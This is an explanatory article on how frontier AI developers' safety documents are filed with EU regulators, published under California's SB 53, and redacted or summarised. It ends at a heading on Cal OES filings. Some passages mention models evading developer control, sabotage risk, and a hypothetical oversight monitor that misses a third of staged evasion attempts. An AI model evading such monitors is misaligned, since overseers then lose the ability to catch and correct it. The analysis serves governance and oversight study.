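# Public disclosure, confidential filings and redaction in frontier AI safety documents

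## What are frontier AI safety documents, and who gets to read them?

Frontier AI safety documents are texts in which developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models explain what severe harm their models could do, how they test for it, and why they consider a model safe enough to release. Such harms include expert-level help with a biological weapon, a major cyberattack, and a model evading its developer's control. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts as one.

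Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Lawmakers then built on these policies. On 10 July 2025 the EU published its Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in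 January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis that the bill uses transparency to secure safety and accountability.

Roughly, the EU has developers send the full text of their documents to a regulator in confidence, while California makes them post documents on their websites. But companies that follow the EU Code sometimes have to publish summaries too, and California receives some material that it keeps from the public.

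### The documents

A framework is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from all its models. (California's term is "frontier AI framework"; the EU Code's is "Safety and Security Framework".) The developer writes it before releasing the models it covers and reviews it at least once a year. Readers can learn from it which capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what it plans to do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) sets one threshold at models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. For that threshold, the company plans, among other measures, to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and search them for signs of trouble.

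A framework covers all models, so it does not include a judgment on whether a particular model's risks are acceptable. Companies that have signed the EU Code make that judgment in a Model Report, which they submit to the AI Office by the time they put the model on the market. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the report to include the test results and a "detailed justification" of why the model's risks are acceptable.

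A system card appears at about the same time but is written for the public. The developer publishes it with a new model and reports which tests it ran, what they showed and which safeguards it added. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a system card can serve as the "transparency report" that developers must post at release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) likens the Model Report to a model card, which is similar to a system card. The comparison is fair for subject matter, but a developer can tell a regulator bound to secrecy a good deal that it would never post online.

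A risk report is a developer's argued assessment of the risk from its models. It shares much of its content with system cards, but explains more explicitly how the test results lead to an overall judgement of the risk. Anthropic now publishes one every three to six months, whereas it publishes system cards when it launches models. Each report covers all the models the company has released, plus certain models that it uses only internally. The company's own experts draft it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. A reader would consult it to learn how much risk remains after all the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

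Anthropic's policy required a written case for any model able to automate AI research, addressing the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, but conceded that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed it, and that doing so rested on more subjective judgements than the company would like. So it wrote this kind of document anyway, a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and published what it called the "external-facing version". A table of scores is enough when a model clearly fails tests for dangerous capabilities, but a developer has to argue its case in writing when the scores are ambiguous.

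The fullest form of such an argument is a safety case, which is structured, backed by evidence, and argues that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety engineers in older industries, such as nuclear power, also use the term. The developer writes the case before the decision it supports, and it has to show why a sceptic should accept that decision. A safety case is a form of argument more than a separate document, so a Model Report or a risk report can contain one even if it isn't labelled as one. Anthropic described the 2024 revision of its policy as drawing on safety case methods, and under the current version a developer should be able to make a "strong argument".

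### How a safety argument fits together

A safety argument has a claim, evidence, and reasoning that connects them. In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that its new model gives novices no serious help in making a biological weapon. Its evidence is a trial in which volunteers without laboratory training attempted harmless tasks that resemble the hard steps of such work. Some used the model and others used only a search engine, and the two groups did equally well. The developer reasons that if the model did help novices, the volunteers who used it should have got further than the others, but they didn't.

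Someone could accept every one of those results and still reject the claim. The tasks may have left out the hardest step, the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference, or the volunteers may have given up after an afternoon when a determined person would spend months. The developer may also have run the trial with the model's refusals switched on. In that case the result would mostly show that the refusals held, and the argument would fail once somebody found a way around them. To raise these objections with confidence, a critic needs to know the task list, the group sizes, the hours allowed and the model's settings. If the developer publishes only "a controlled trial found no meaningful help to novices", the reader has the claim and a hint of the reasoning, but must take the evidence on trust.

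Safety arguments are easiest to make when the model is unable to do the harmful thing. In its policy's discussion of sabotage by AI systems, Anthropic expects that the case can at first rely heavily on what the models can't do. As the models become more capable, the developer will probably also have to rely on limits on what they can reach inside the company, monitoring of their behaviour, and evidence that they have no inclination to deceive. More and more of the evidence then concerns the developer's own defences, which a company has good reason to keep private.

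The main difficulty with publishing safety documents is that the details readers need to check an argument are often the ones that help competitors or attackers. The task list from the invented trial would show a sceptical biologist whether the developer had tested the hard steps, but it would also show a would-be weapon maker which steps are hard. Security measures raise the same problem. In 2024 Anthropic announced the use of decoys, including fake model weights (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model). Nobody can judge how good the decoys are without knowing what they look like and where they sit, which would also help a thief. Commercial secrets are another example. A developer might argue that a new model can't be much more dangerous than the last because it came from the same training method with slightly more computing power,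 but proving this would mean describing the method and the computing power to rivals. Group sizes and scoring rules rarely help anyone build a weapon, but the conflict affects enough of the important evidence that developers don't write one text for everybody.

### Who reads what

Developer staff have the most access, though it varies among them. Anthropic shares the complete text of each risk report with at least 200 employees and a version with minimal cuts with the rest of its regular staff. Under its policy until July 2026, Anthropic promised them the complete text too. The company attributed the change to its growth and to information that is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body within Anthropic's governance, also receive the report.

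The next group is external reviewers, people or organisations outside the developer who read non-public evidence and report on it. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewer sees everything except what the company must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights, so an outside reviewer may well read more than an ordinary employee. The reviewer then publishes an opinion without revealing the confidential parts. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and has committed to it only in some circumstances, chiefly when a report covers models past its automated-research threshold and the public version lacks information that an outside safety researcher would need.

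The EU's AI Office receives more than its Californian counterpart, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires some, so its officials can read the whole argument for releasing a model. Cal OES gets reports of serious incidents, and summaries of how the largest developers assess the risks of using their own models internally. Beyond those filings, its officials mostly rely on what developers publish.

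Business customers, meaning companies that build a developer's model into their own products, get narrower access. The Code's transparency chapter, available in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web edition, entitles them to documentation on the model. They can also request any other information they need to understand its abilities and limitations, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days. Developers may protect trade secrets when sharing this information. It is meant to help customers use the model properly and meet their own legal duties, so it needn't include the case for releasing the model. The Code only encourages signatories to consider making the same documentation public.

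The public has the least access. It includes independent researchers and journalists as well as rival companies and criminals, and a developer can't post a document for only some of them.

### Four ways text stays out of public view

The first is confidential filing, in which the developer gives a document to a public authority that must not pass it on. Developers submit Model Reports to the AI Office on these terms. In California, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An outsider may know from the law that a filing should exist, but has no published version that shows where information was withheld.

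Redaction is the removal of specific text from a document that the developer otherwise publishes. California law requires the developer to describe the kind of material it cut and its reasons, as far as it can without revealing the secret. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required the company to disclose each redaction in a public risk report. Readers can normally see that text is missing, and perhaps learn roughly why, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the text is material, meaning that it would change a careful reader's view of the conclusion.

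Signatories of the EU Code publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, criticised this condition for sharply limiting public scrutiny. Readers of a summary know that a longer document exists, but they can't see which results the author left out, how strong the evidence is for each claim, or what doubts the full text expresses.

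Omission leaves the least trace, because the developer never includes the material and the finished document looks complete. Outsiders can detect an omission only by comparing the document with something else, such as a legal requirement or an earlier promise. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, made such a comparison in September 2026. The group alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models, and had not done so for its latest releases.

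Without a developer's promise to compare against, outsiders can conclude little from a missing safety disclosure. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers found a published safety result that they could match to a specific model for 31 releases, and no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. The companies may have tested some of those 813 in private, but the public record doesn't show which.

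## What does the EU AI Office receive, and what keeps it confidential?

Developers send the AI Office safety documents, including Model Reports, under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which Samwald and colleagues drafted. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harms from the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. The Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so probably far fewer than 21 file Model Reports.

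### What a developer files, and when

The AI Office receives the framework first. A signatory has to confirm the framework, which means obtaining whatever approvals its own governance rules require, at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. Under Measure 1.4, it then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the unredacted text, so the office should have the framework about a week before release at the latest. Updates follow the same five-day rule, and each needs a changelog explaining how and why the text changed.

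A framework must include information that a company would rarely volunteer in public. For each risk it divides into tiers, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and give the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The signatory must also say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model.

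The signatory's yearly review of its framework also covers any failures to follow it, and the reasons for them. Measure 1.4 mentions only the framework and its updates. If the signatory finds a breach but leaves the framework unchanged, the AI Office may have to ask for the review to learn of the breach.

The Model Report is far more detailed. It starts with an outline of the model's architecture, its training method and data, how it differs from the company's other models, and what the company has used it for, including work on other AI models. The company also supplies the model's specification, which sets out how the model should behave and which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

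The signatory then argues for release by justifying the risks and stating its safety margins, along with the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, if one of those conditions comes true, that is a reason to update the report.

Under Measure 7.3, the signatory provides all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, and describes the tasks, the scoring, and what its staff did to draw out the model's full abilities. It compares the scores with human performance where it can. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Because the samples are random, the company can't just pick the five that look best. In the invented bioweapons trial described earlier, the AI Office should learn which tasks the volunteers attempted, how the company scored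 them, and whether the model's refusals were on.

The report also describes the company's security measures, the kinds of attacker they should keep out, and the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months. Measure 7.5 adds any information the AI Office needs to see how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The text's examples include a newly found scaling law (a regularity that links a model's performance to its size, data or computing power), a novel architecture, and a better method of spreading training across many sites. Any of these could be among a developer's most valuable secrets.

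A signatory includes reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. A signatory that used no outside evaluator has to explain how it met the Code's conditions for doing without one. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail throughout their own reports.

The company must submit all this unredacted by the time it places the model on the market. Measure 7.7 makes one exception, for redactions that national security law requires. The exception isn't limited to the laws of EU countries, so an American developer could presumably rely on US law, for example if a test used classified information. The company doesn't have to describe what it removed under this exception.

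The Code sets no period for the AI Office to read the report before release, so a company can file on launch day and still comply. It can file up to 15 business days late, about three weeks, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the justification for accepting the risks and information on the wider risk landscape, but the full evaluation results, sample outputs and descriptions of safeguards can come later. Officials may therefore have the company's reasoning but not most of the evidence for it during the first three weeks after launch.

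After release, the signatory must update the report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, such as a serious incident or a gain in the model's abilities. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant about the model has changed, a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or the model meets the Code's test for being no riskier than one already assessed. The signatory must give the AI Office access to each update within five business days of confirming it.

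Some material stays with the company until the AI Office asks for it. Under Measure 10.1, the signatory keeps detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it is integrated into products, and the evaluations and safeguards for at least 10 years after release. It also keeps track of the key decisions in its risk assessment, though it may wait for a request before compiling them.

### Incident reports

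Reports of serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. Each deadline depends on the harm and runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly.

| Harm linked to the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
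| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger a report. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the company has done about it. The root-cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed, can come later. The company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

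Signatories to the Code send incident reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. They may redact these reports only as far as other EU law requires, most obviously data protection law. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat less reluctant to file early.

### What the Code makes public

Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may remove material to keep safeguards and security measures effective and to protect sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but it doesn't have to include the justification for accepting the risks, which is the core of the full report.

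The measure doesn't settle who decides what is necessary. A company can argue that publication rarely is, since the AI Office has the full report and can act on it. But under the Code's recitals, signatories interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating risk, and recognise the importance of involving academics and civil society in understanding what models do. If outside researchers can find faults that officials miss, a public summary is necessary for almost any frontier model. The recitals make this broader reading the better one, but the narrow reading is easier for companies, and they apply the test first.

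Signatories also need not publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code or have completed the full risk assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to make the comparison. A company could therefore release a series of modest upgrades without publishing a summary for any of them, though the AI Office would still receive its argument for why each one qualifies.

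Measure 10.2 doesn't require signatories to mark, describe or explain what they remove. California's law does require a description, as far as one can be given without revealing the secret. The difference matters more because a summary can omit a failed test without leaving a visible gap. The chapter's glossary also doesn't define "sensitive commercial information", which ordinarily covers more than trade secrets. The AI Office could compare the summary with the full report, but Measure 10.2 doesn't require it to do so, or to tell anyone if the summary is misleading.

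The AI Act imposes no general duty to publish safety evaluations. It does require providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they trained on, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### The duties that bind the Commission

The Code binds only its signatories, so the Commission's duty of secrecy comes from the AI Act. Article 55, which sets extra obligations for models with systemic risk, applies Article 78's confidentiality rules to any information or documentation that authorities obtain under it, expressly including trade secrets. Article 53(7) does the same for the documentation that all providers of general-purpose models must keep.

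*Recital 167*, in the Act's preamble, lists the interests that the confidentiality rules protect. These include intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, as well as the effective implementation of the Act, public and national security, and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings. The Commission can therefore have its own reasons to keep a filing private, even when the company wouldn't mind publication. The confidentiality duty doesn't bind the company, which may publish its Model Report whenever it likes. Measure 7.7 even lets it file by sending the AI Office a public link.

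Article 78 applies from 2 August 2025, the same day as the providers' own duties, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Summaries of the Act disagree on this date, probably because Article 113 makes Article 78 an exception to the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several other dates but did not change this one or Article 78 itself. The Commission therefore owed confidentiality to the first companies that filed, a year before it could fine anyone for failing to comply.

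The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, added more detailed rules, including rules for proceedings in which the Commission may fine a model provider. Its confidentiality article covers documents the Commission obtains for such proceedings, so an ordinary Model Report, filed at launch, still depends on Article 78 for its confidentiality.

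A company facing a fine needs to see the evidence against it, and some of that evidence may belong to other companies, such as a business customer that complained. The company can see nothing until the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, when it receives the documents those findings mention, with business secrets redacted. The Commission shows the complete, unredacted file only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has hired, and they may not pass the contents on to the company. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or the three years after it, both the expert and the company must tell the Commission, and the expert must confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. In exceptional cases the Commission may withhold a document even from these outside experts, if disclosure would harm its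 owner more than it would help the defence.

The same regulation contains the checks on secrecy claims that Measure 10.2 lacks. The Commission may require a company to substantiate its claim for each document or part of a document, supply a version with clear redactions, and briefly describe each redacted piece in non-confidential terms. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. EU rule-makers apparently consider these duties workable for documents about AI models. But the duties apply in proceedings, at the Commission's discretion, and mainly serve the parties to the case.

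The Commission may also disclose information against a company's wishes if it decides that the material isn't confidential, or that there is "an overriding interest in its disclosure". The company has a week to object. If it does, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and then wait at least another week before disclosing. The article doesn't specify whose interest counts, but the regulation's preamble describes weighing the accused company's right to be heard against the harm to whoever supplied the document. On that reading, the exception would be of little use to a journalist, even though it resembles a public-interest exception.

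### Could a journalist obtain a Model Report?

A journalist who wants these filings would have to use Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents. Any EU citizen or resident can ask for a document the Commission holds, including one it received from a company, without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and can then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

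The Commission must refuse access where disclosure would undermine certain interests. The obvious exception for a Model Report is the one protecting commercial interests. Another protects the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits. Neither exception applies if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The exception for public security has no such limit. It could cover parts of a Model Report, which describes the defences around the model's weights and may describe tests of the model's knowledge of weapons.

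The commercial exception wouldn't necessarily cover the whole report. The Commission has to release any part to which no exception applies, and it normally consults the company first if it's unclear whether one does. The company could easily defend keeping its architecture and its plans for the next six months secret, but it would have a harder time defending secrecy for the list of risks it assessed or the way it scored a test. An exception also applies only for as long as the content justifies it, so an applicant has a better chance of getting a report on a model the company has since withdrawn than one on its current flagship.

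Whether the exception for investigations covers a Model Report depends on what the Commission is doing with it. Companies routinely file these reports for new models, and that isn't obviously an investigation, though the Commission might argue that its supervision amounts to one. Its position would be much stronger if it opened proceedings. In merger, cartel and state-aid cases, the EU's courts allow the Commission to presume that releasing documents from its file would cause harm, without examining each one, partly because the rules for those cases restrict who may see the file. The implementing regulation restricts access in much the same way, so the Commission could plausibly claim the same presumption for an AI case. The comparison is weaker for a report outside any proceedings, and the EU's courts have upheld the release of clinical reports on medicines over the manufacturers' objections.

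An applicant who argues that an overriding public interest justifies disclosure needs a specific reason, since the courts rarely accept a general appeal to transparency. A serious incident involving the model would help, as would signs that the company's public summary was misleading. The Commission would probably reply that its officials' review of the report already serves the public interest in safety, and that companies would write less candid reports if they expected them to become public. The argument about candour is somewhat persuasive because the Code is voluntary, but the Commission can also demand documents under the Act, and a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

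Article 78 doesn't clearly override the access law. In merger cases, where neither the merger regulation nor the access law expressly took precedence, the Court of Justice held that the Commission must apply each in a way compatible with the other. For most of a Model Report the result may be the same either way, because trade secrets and security details fall under an exception in the access law.

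There seems to be no public record of anyone requesting a Model Report or being refused one. Going by cases in other fields, a request for a full current report would almost certainly fail. A request for parts of an old report, or for letters showing which companies filed and when, would have a better chance. The filing dates alone would let outsiders check whether a company had filed by launch day.

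### Who else may read a filing

Under the Code, Model Reports go only to the AI Office. National authorities receive incident reports where applicable. Help Net Security reports that the AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities oversee other AI systems in their own countries.

The AI Office must share information about products more widely. Since the amendments of July 2026, it also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot from the model's developer. The European Parliament and Council require it to send the national authority where the company is based a copy of any request for information about such a system. It must also share what outside experts and auditors find when they help it monitor these systems. If it finds a breach, it must publish its decision, including the company's name, the main content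 and any penalty, while taking account of the company's legitimate interest in protecting confidential information.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Act lets the panel ask the Commission to request information from a developer when the panel needs it for its work, but members don't automatically receive every Model Report. The Commission can also appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, without the open call for applicants it would normally need.

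Appointed experts could see more than any Model Report contains. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, with as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company doesn't learn what the evaluators tried, since test questions are less useful once a developer knows them.

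The European Commission requires these experts to declare their interests, commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols. They are also bound by the same treaty rule on professional secrecy as EU officials. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission looks at contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may submit a reasoned objection to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

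Companies and campaigners also sit on the Act's Advisory Forum. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Office updated the Forum on its enforcement work at a meeting on 16 November 2026. He doesn't mention the Office sharing any filings.

### Companies outside the Code

A company that hasn't signed the Code has no duty to write a Model Report in the Code's format or to publish a summary under Measure 10.2, but the AI Act's obligations still apply to it. Under Article 55, if it doesn't follow a harmonised European standard either, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 78 protects the confidentiality of anything the authorities obtain this way, just as it does for companies that have signed.

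It is harder to guess what the AI Office holds on a company that hasn't signed the Code. For a signatory's new frontier model, outsiders know from the Code that a framework and a Model Report should exist, and roughly what is in them. For Meta, or for a Chinese developer that hasn't signed, the contents of the filing depend on what the company chose to send and what the AI Office asked for. The Commission presents the Code as involving less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance by other means.

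### The first requests for information

The AI Office began using its power to demand information within a month of gaining it. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm analysis on Mondaq, gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the AI Office.

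The Commission hasn't published a list of recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report from October, reports that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. This conflicts with the Mondaq account, which applies the figure of 30 to the requests about training data. In November Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

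The requests had a confusing title, "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request, though it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding under a separate article of the Act, and Mätzler warns that these requests weren't as simple as the title suggests.

Several of the safety topics overlap with what Model Reports already cover, including security measures and the role of outside evaluators. The AI Office may have found gaps in the reports. It may also have written to companies that hadn't signed the Code, or that hadn't yet had to file, since models released before August 2025 have a transitional period, as Arab48 notes. The requests aren't in themselves evidence of a breach. If the replies fall short, the AI Office can evaluate the model, and each request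 restarts the Commission's five-year period for imposing a fine.

The AI Office can also learn from complaints and whistleblowers whether a company's filing is complete. Verdict reports that the Commission has introduced tools for both and that submissions are confidential. The Code lists not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks as one sign of a healthy risk culture. An employee who has read a company's internal test results can therefore tell the AI Office what the Model Report left out.

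## What must be published in California, and what may be cut?

Under SB 53, no official receives anything like an EU Model Report, and developers decide, at least at first, what to cut from the safety documents they publish.

The law applies to frontier developers, which the California Legislature defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fine-tuning and later training count towards the total. A company therefore comes under the law as soon as it starts a large enough training run. The heavier duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's hearing on 11 September, gives 10²⁵ operations as the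 EU's default threshold, so a model too small for California's law can still need a Model Report in the EU.

The safety content of the public documents needs to cover only "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

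### The framework and the transparency report

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house
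5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. securing unreleased model weights against theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. internal governance to make sure that staff follow these processes
10. assessing and managing risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

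The word "approaches" makes this a weak requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the bill sets no standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A developer that never uses outside evaluators could probably satisfy the topic on outside parties by saying so. But the act requires a large developer to implement and comply with its framework as well as publish it. The developer must also publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification.

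A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer's report contains almost nothing about safety. It gives a website address, a contact method, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

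California's law sets no minimum content for these summaries. It encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their reports but doesn't require them to. For the invented bioweapons trial, the sentence "a controlled trial found no meaningful help to novices" might well be a sufficient summary of the assessment and its result. The AI Office would see far more about that trial.

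### The redaction clause

Subdivision (f) of section 22757.12 governs redactions. It applies when a developer "publishes documents to comply with this section". Those documents include the framework, the justification for each change to it, and the transparency report. The subdivision doesn't cover a risk report that a developer publishes voluntarily, unless the developer is using it to meet one of these duties. It also doesn't cover confidential filings with Cal OES, since the developer doesn't publish them.

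A developer may make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The list doesn't include embarrassment, fear of lawsuits or ordinary commercial sensitivity, so it is narrower than the EU Code's "sensitive commercial information". It also doesn't include compliance with foreign law. Read literally, it doesn't cover another company's trade secrets either, because the clause refers to "the frontier developer's trade secrets". To redact a testing contractor's secrets, a developer would have to argue that some other law forbids it to reveal them.

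The act doesn't define "necessary". In the word's ordinary sense, a cut is necessary only if publishing the text would do the harm in question and a smaller cut wouldn't prevent it. A developer could defend removing the exact phrases its monitoring software looks for, but not the whole section on monitoring. The act is also to be construed liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and the legislature declared its intent to create more transparency. Both favour a strict reading of "necessary", but the developer is the first to decide which cuts are necessary.

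A developer that posts a redacted document has to explain there the "character and justification" of what it removed. The character is the kind of material removed, and the justification is why one of the permitted grounds applies. "Removed for security reasons" gives a ground but doesn't describe the material or explain why the ground applies. "We removed two paragraphs on how our filters detect questions about pathogens, because attackers could use them to reword their requests" does both, and it gives readers some idea of how much of the argument is missing. The act doesn't specify whether each redaction needs its own description or one general note is enough. Anthropic's policy of disclosing every redaction in its public risk reports would satisfy either reading.

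The duty to describe a redaction applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If a passage concerns an unfixed security hole, even naming the affected system could help an attacker, so the developer may describe less. At the extreme, a developer could claim that the existence of a passage is itself sensitive and leave the cut unmarked. The published document would then look complete, and only someone with the full text could tell that the developer had applied the exception too broadly.

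The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The act doesn't specify when this period starts, though publication of the redacted version is the natural point.

Nobody has to approve a cut in advance, and nobody outside the company routinely sees the full text. The developer doesn't file it with Cal OES or the Attorney General, and the act gives neither office an express right to request it. SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would presumably have to use the office's general investigative powers, or sue and ask the court to order the company to produce the text. Because of the five-year rule, the full text should still exist, but the Attorney General first needs a reason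 to look for it. If the developer has also signed the EU Code, the AI Office should have the whole framework, though it has to keep it confidential.

### A deleted paragraph and an unwritten one

Suppose two large developers, Alder and Birch, each use an automated monitor to catch their most capable model if it tries to evade oversight inside the company. Both have found that their monitor misses about a third of staged attempts. Alder's internal framework includes a paragraph on the miss rate and the company's plan to reduce it, but Alder deletes that paragraph from the copy on its website. Birch's managers know their monitor's miss rate, but Birch never writes it into its framework. Both published frameworks state that the company monitors internal use with automated tools.

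Because Alder redacted a paragraph, it must describe in the published document what kind of material it removed and why. The redaction must be necessary on one of the permitted grounds, and Alder must keep the removed paragraph for five years. Birch removed no text, so it has nothing to explain or keep. Its framework arguably covers the required topic, since it describes how the company approaches risk from internal use. A reader who compared the two documents would see a gap only in Alder's, and might well trust Birch more.

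Alder could have avoided the duty quite easily. The act doesn't define "redaction", and it would be hard to call the omission one if Alder had struck the paragraph from a draft before adopting the framework, or put it in a separate internal manual. But a developer has to publish the framework that it implements and complies with, so if its staff follow a longer version, the text missing from the published one is naturally a redaction.

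The act limits what Birch can leave out. If the paragraph had been the framework's only treatment of a required topic, cutting it would have made the framework incomplete, and a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document risks a penalty. The act also separately bans misleading statements, so Birch would probably break it by claiming on its website that its monitor reliably catches evasion. Birch can avoid both problems with one careful, general sentence in the framework.

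If the paragraph was in last year's published framework, removing it is a modification. If that modification is material, the developer has to publish a justification within 30 days. Anyone who saved the old version can also see exactly what was removed.

A large developer also has a reason to leave commitments out of its framework, because it can face a penalty for failing to comply with the ones it includes. Omission is easier still in transparency reports, because leaving a failed test out of a summary isn't a redaction. The developer has to summarise the results of its assessments, so a summary without the failed test could be non-compliant or misleading, but nobody outside the company would know to ask about it.

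### What goes to Cal OES in confidence

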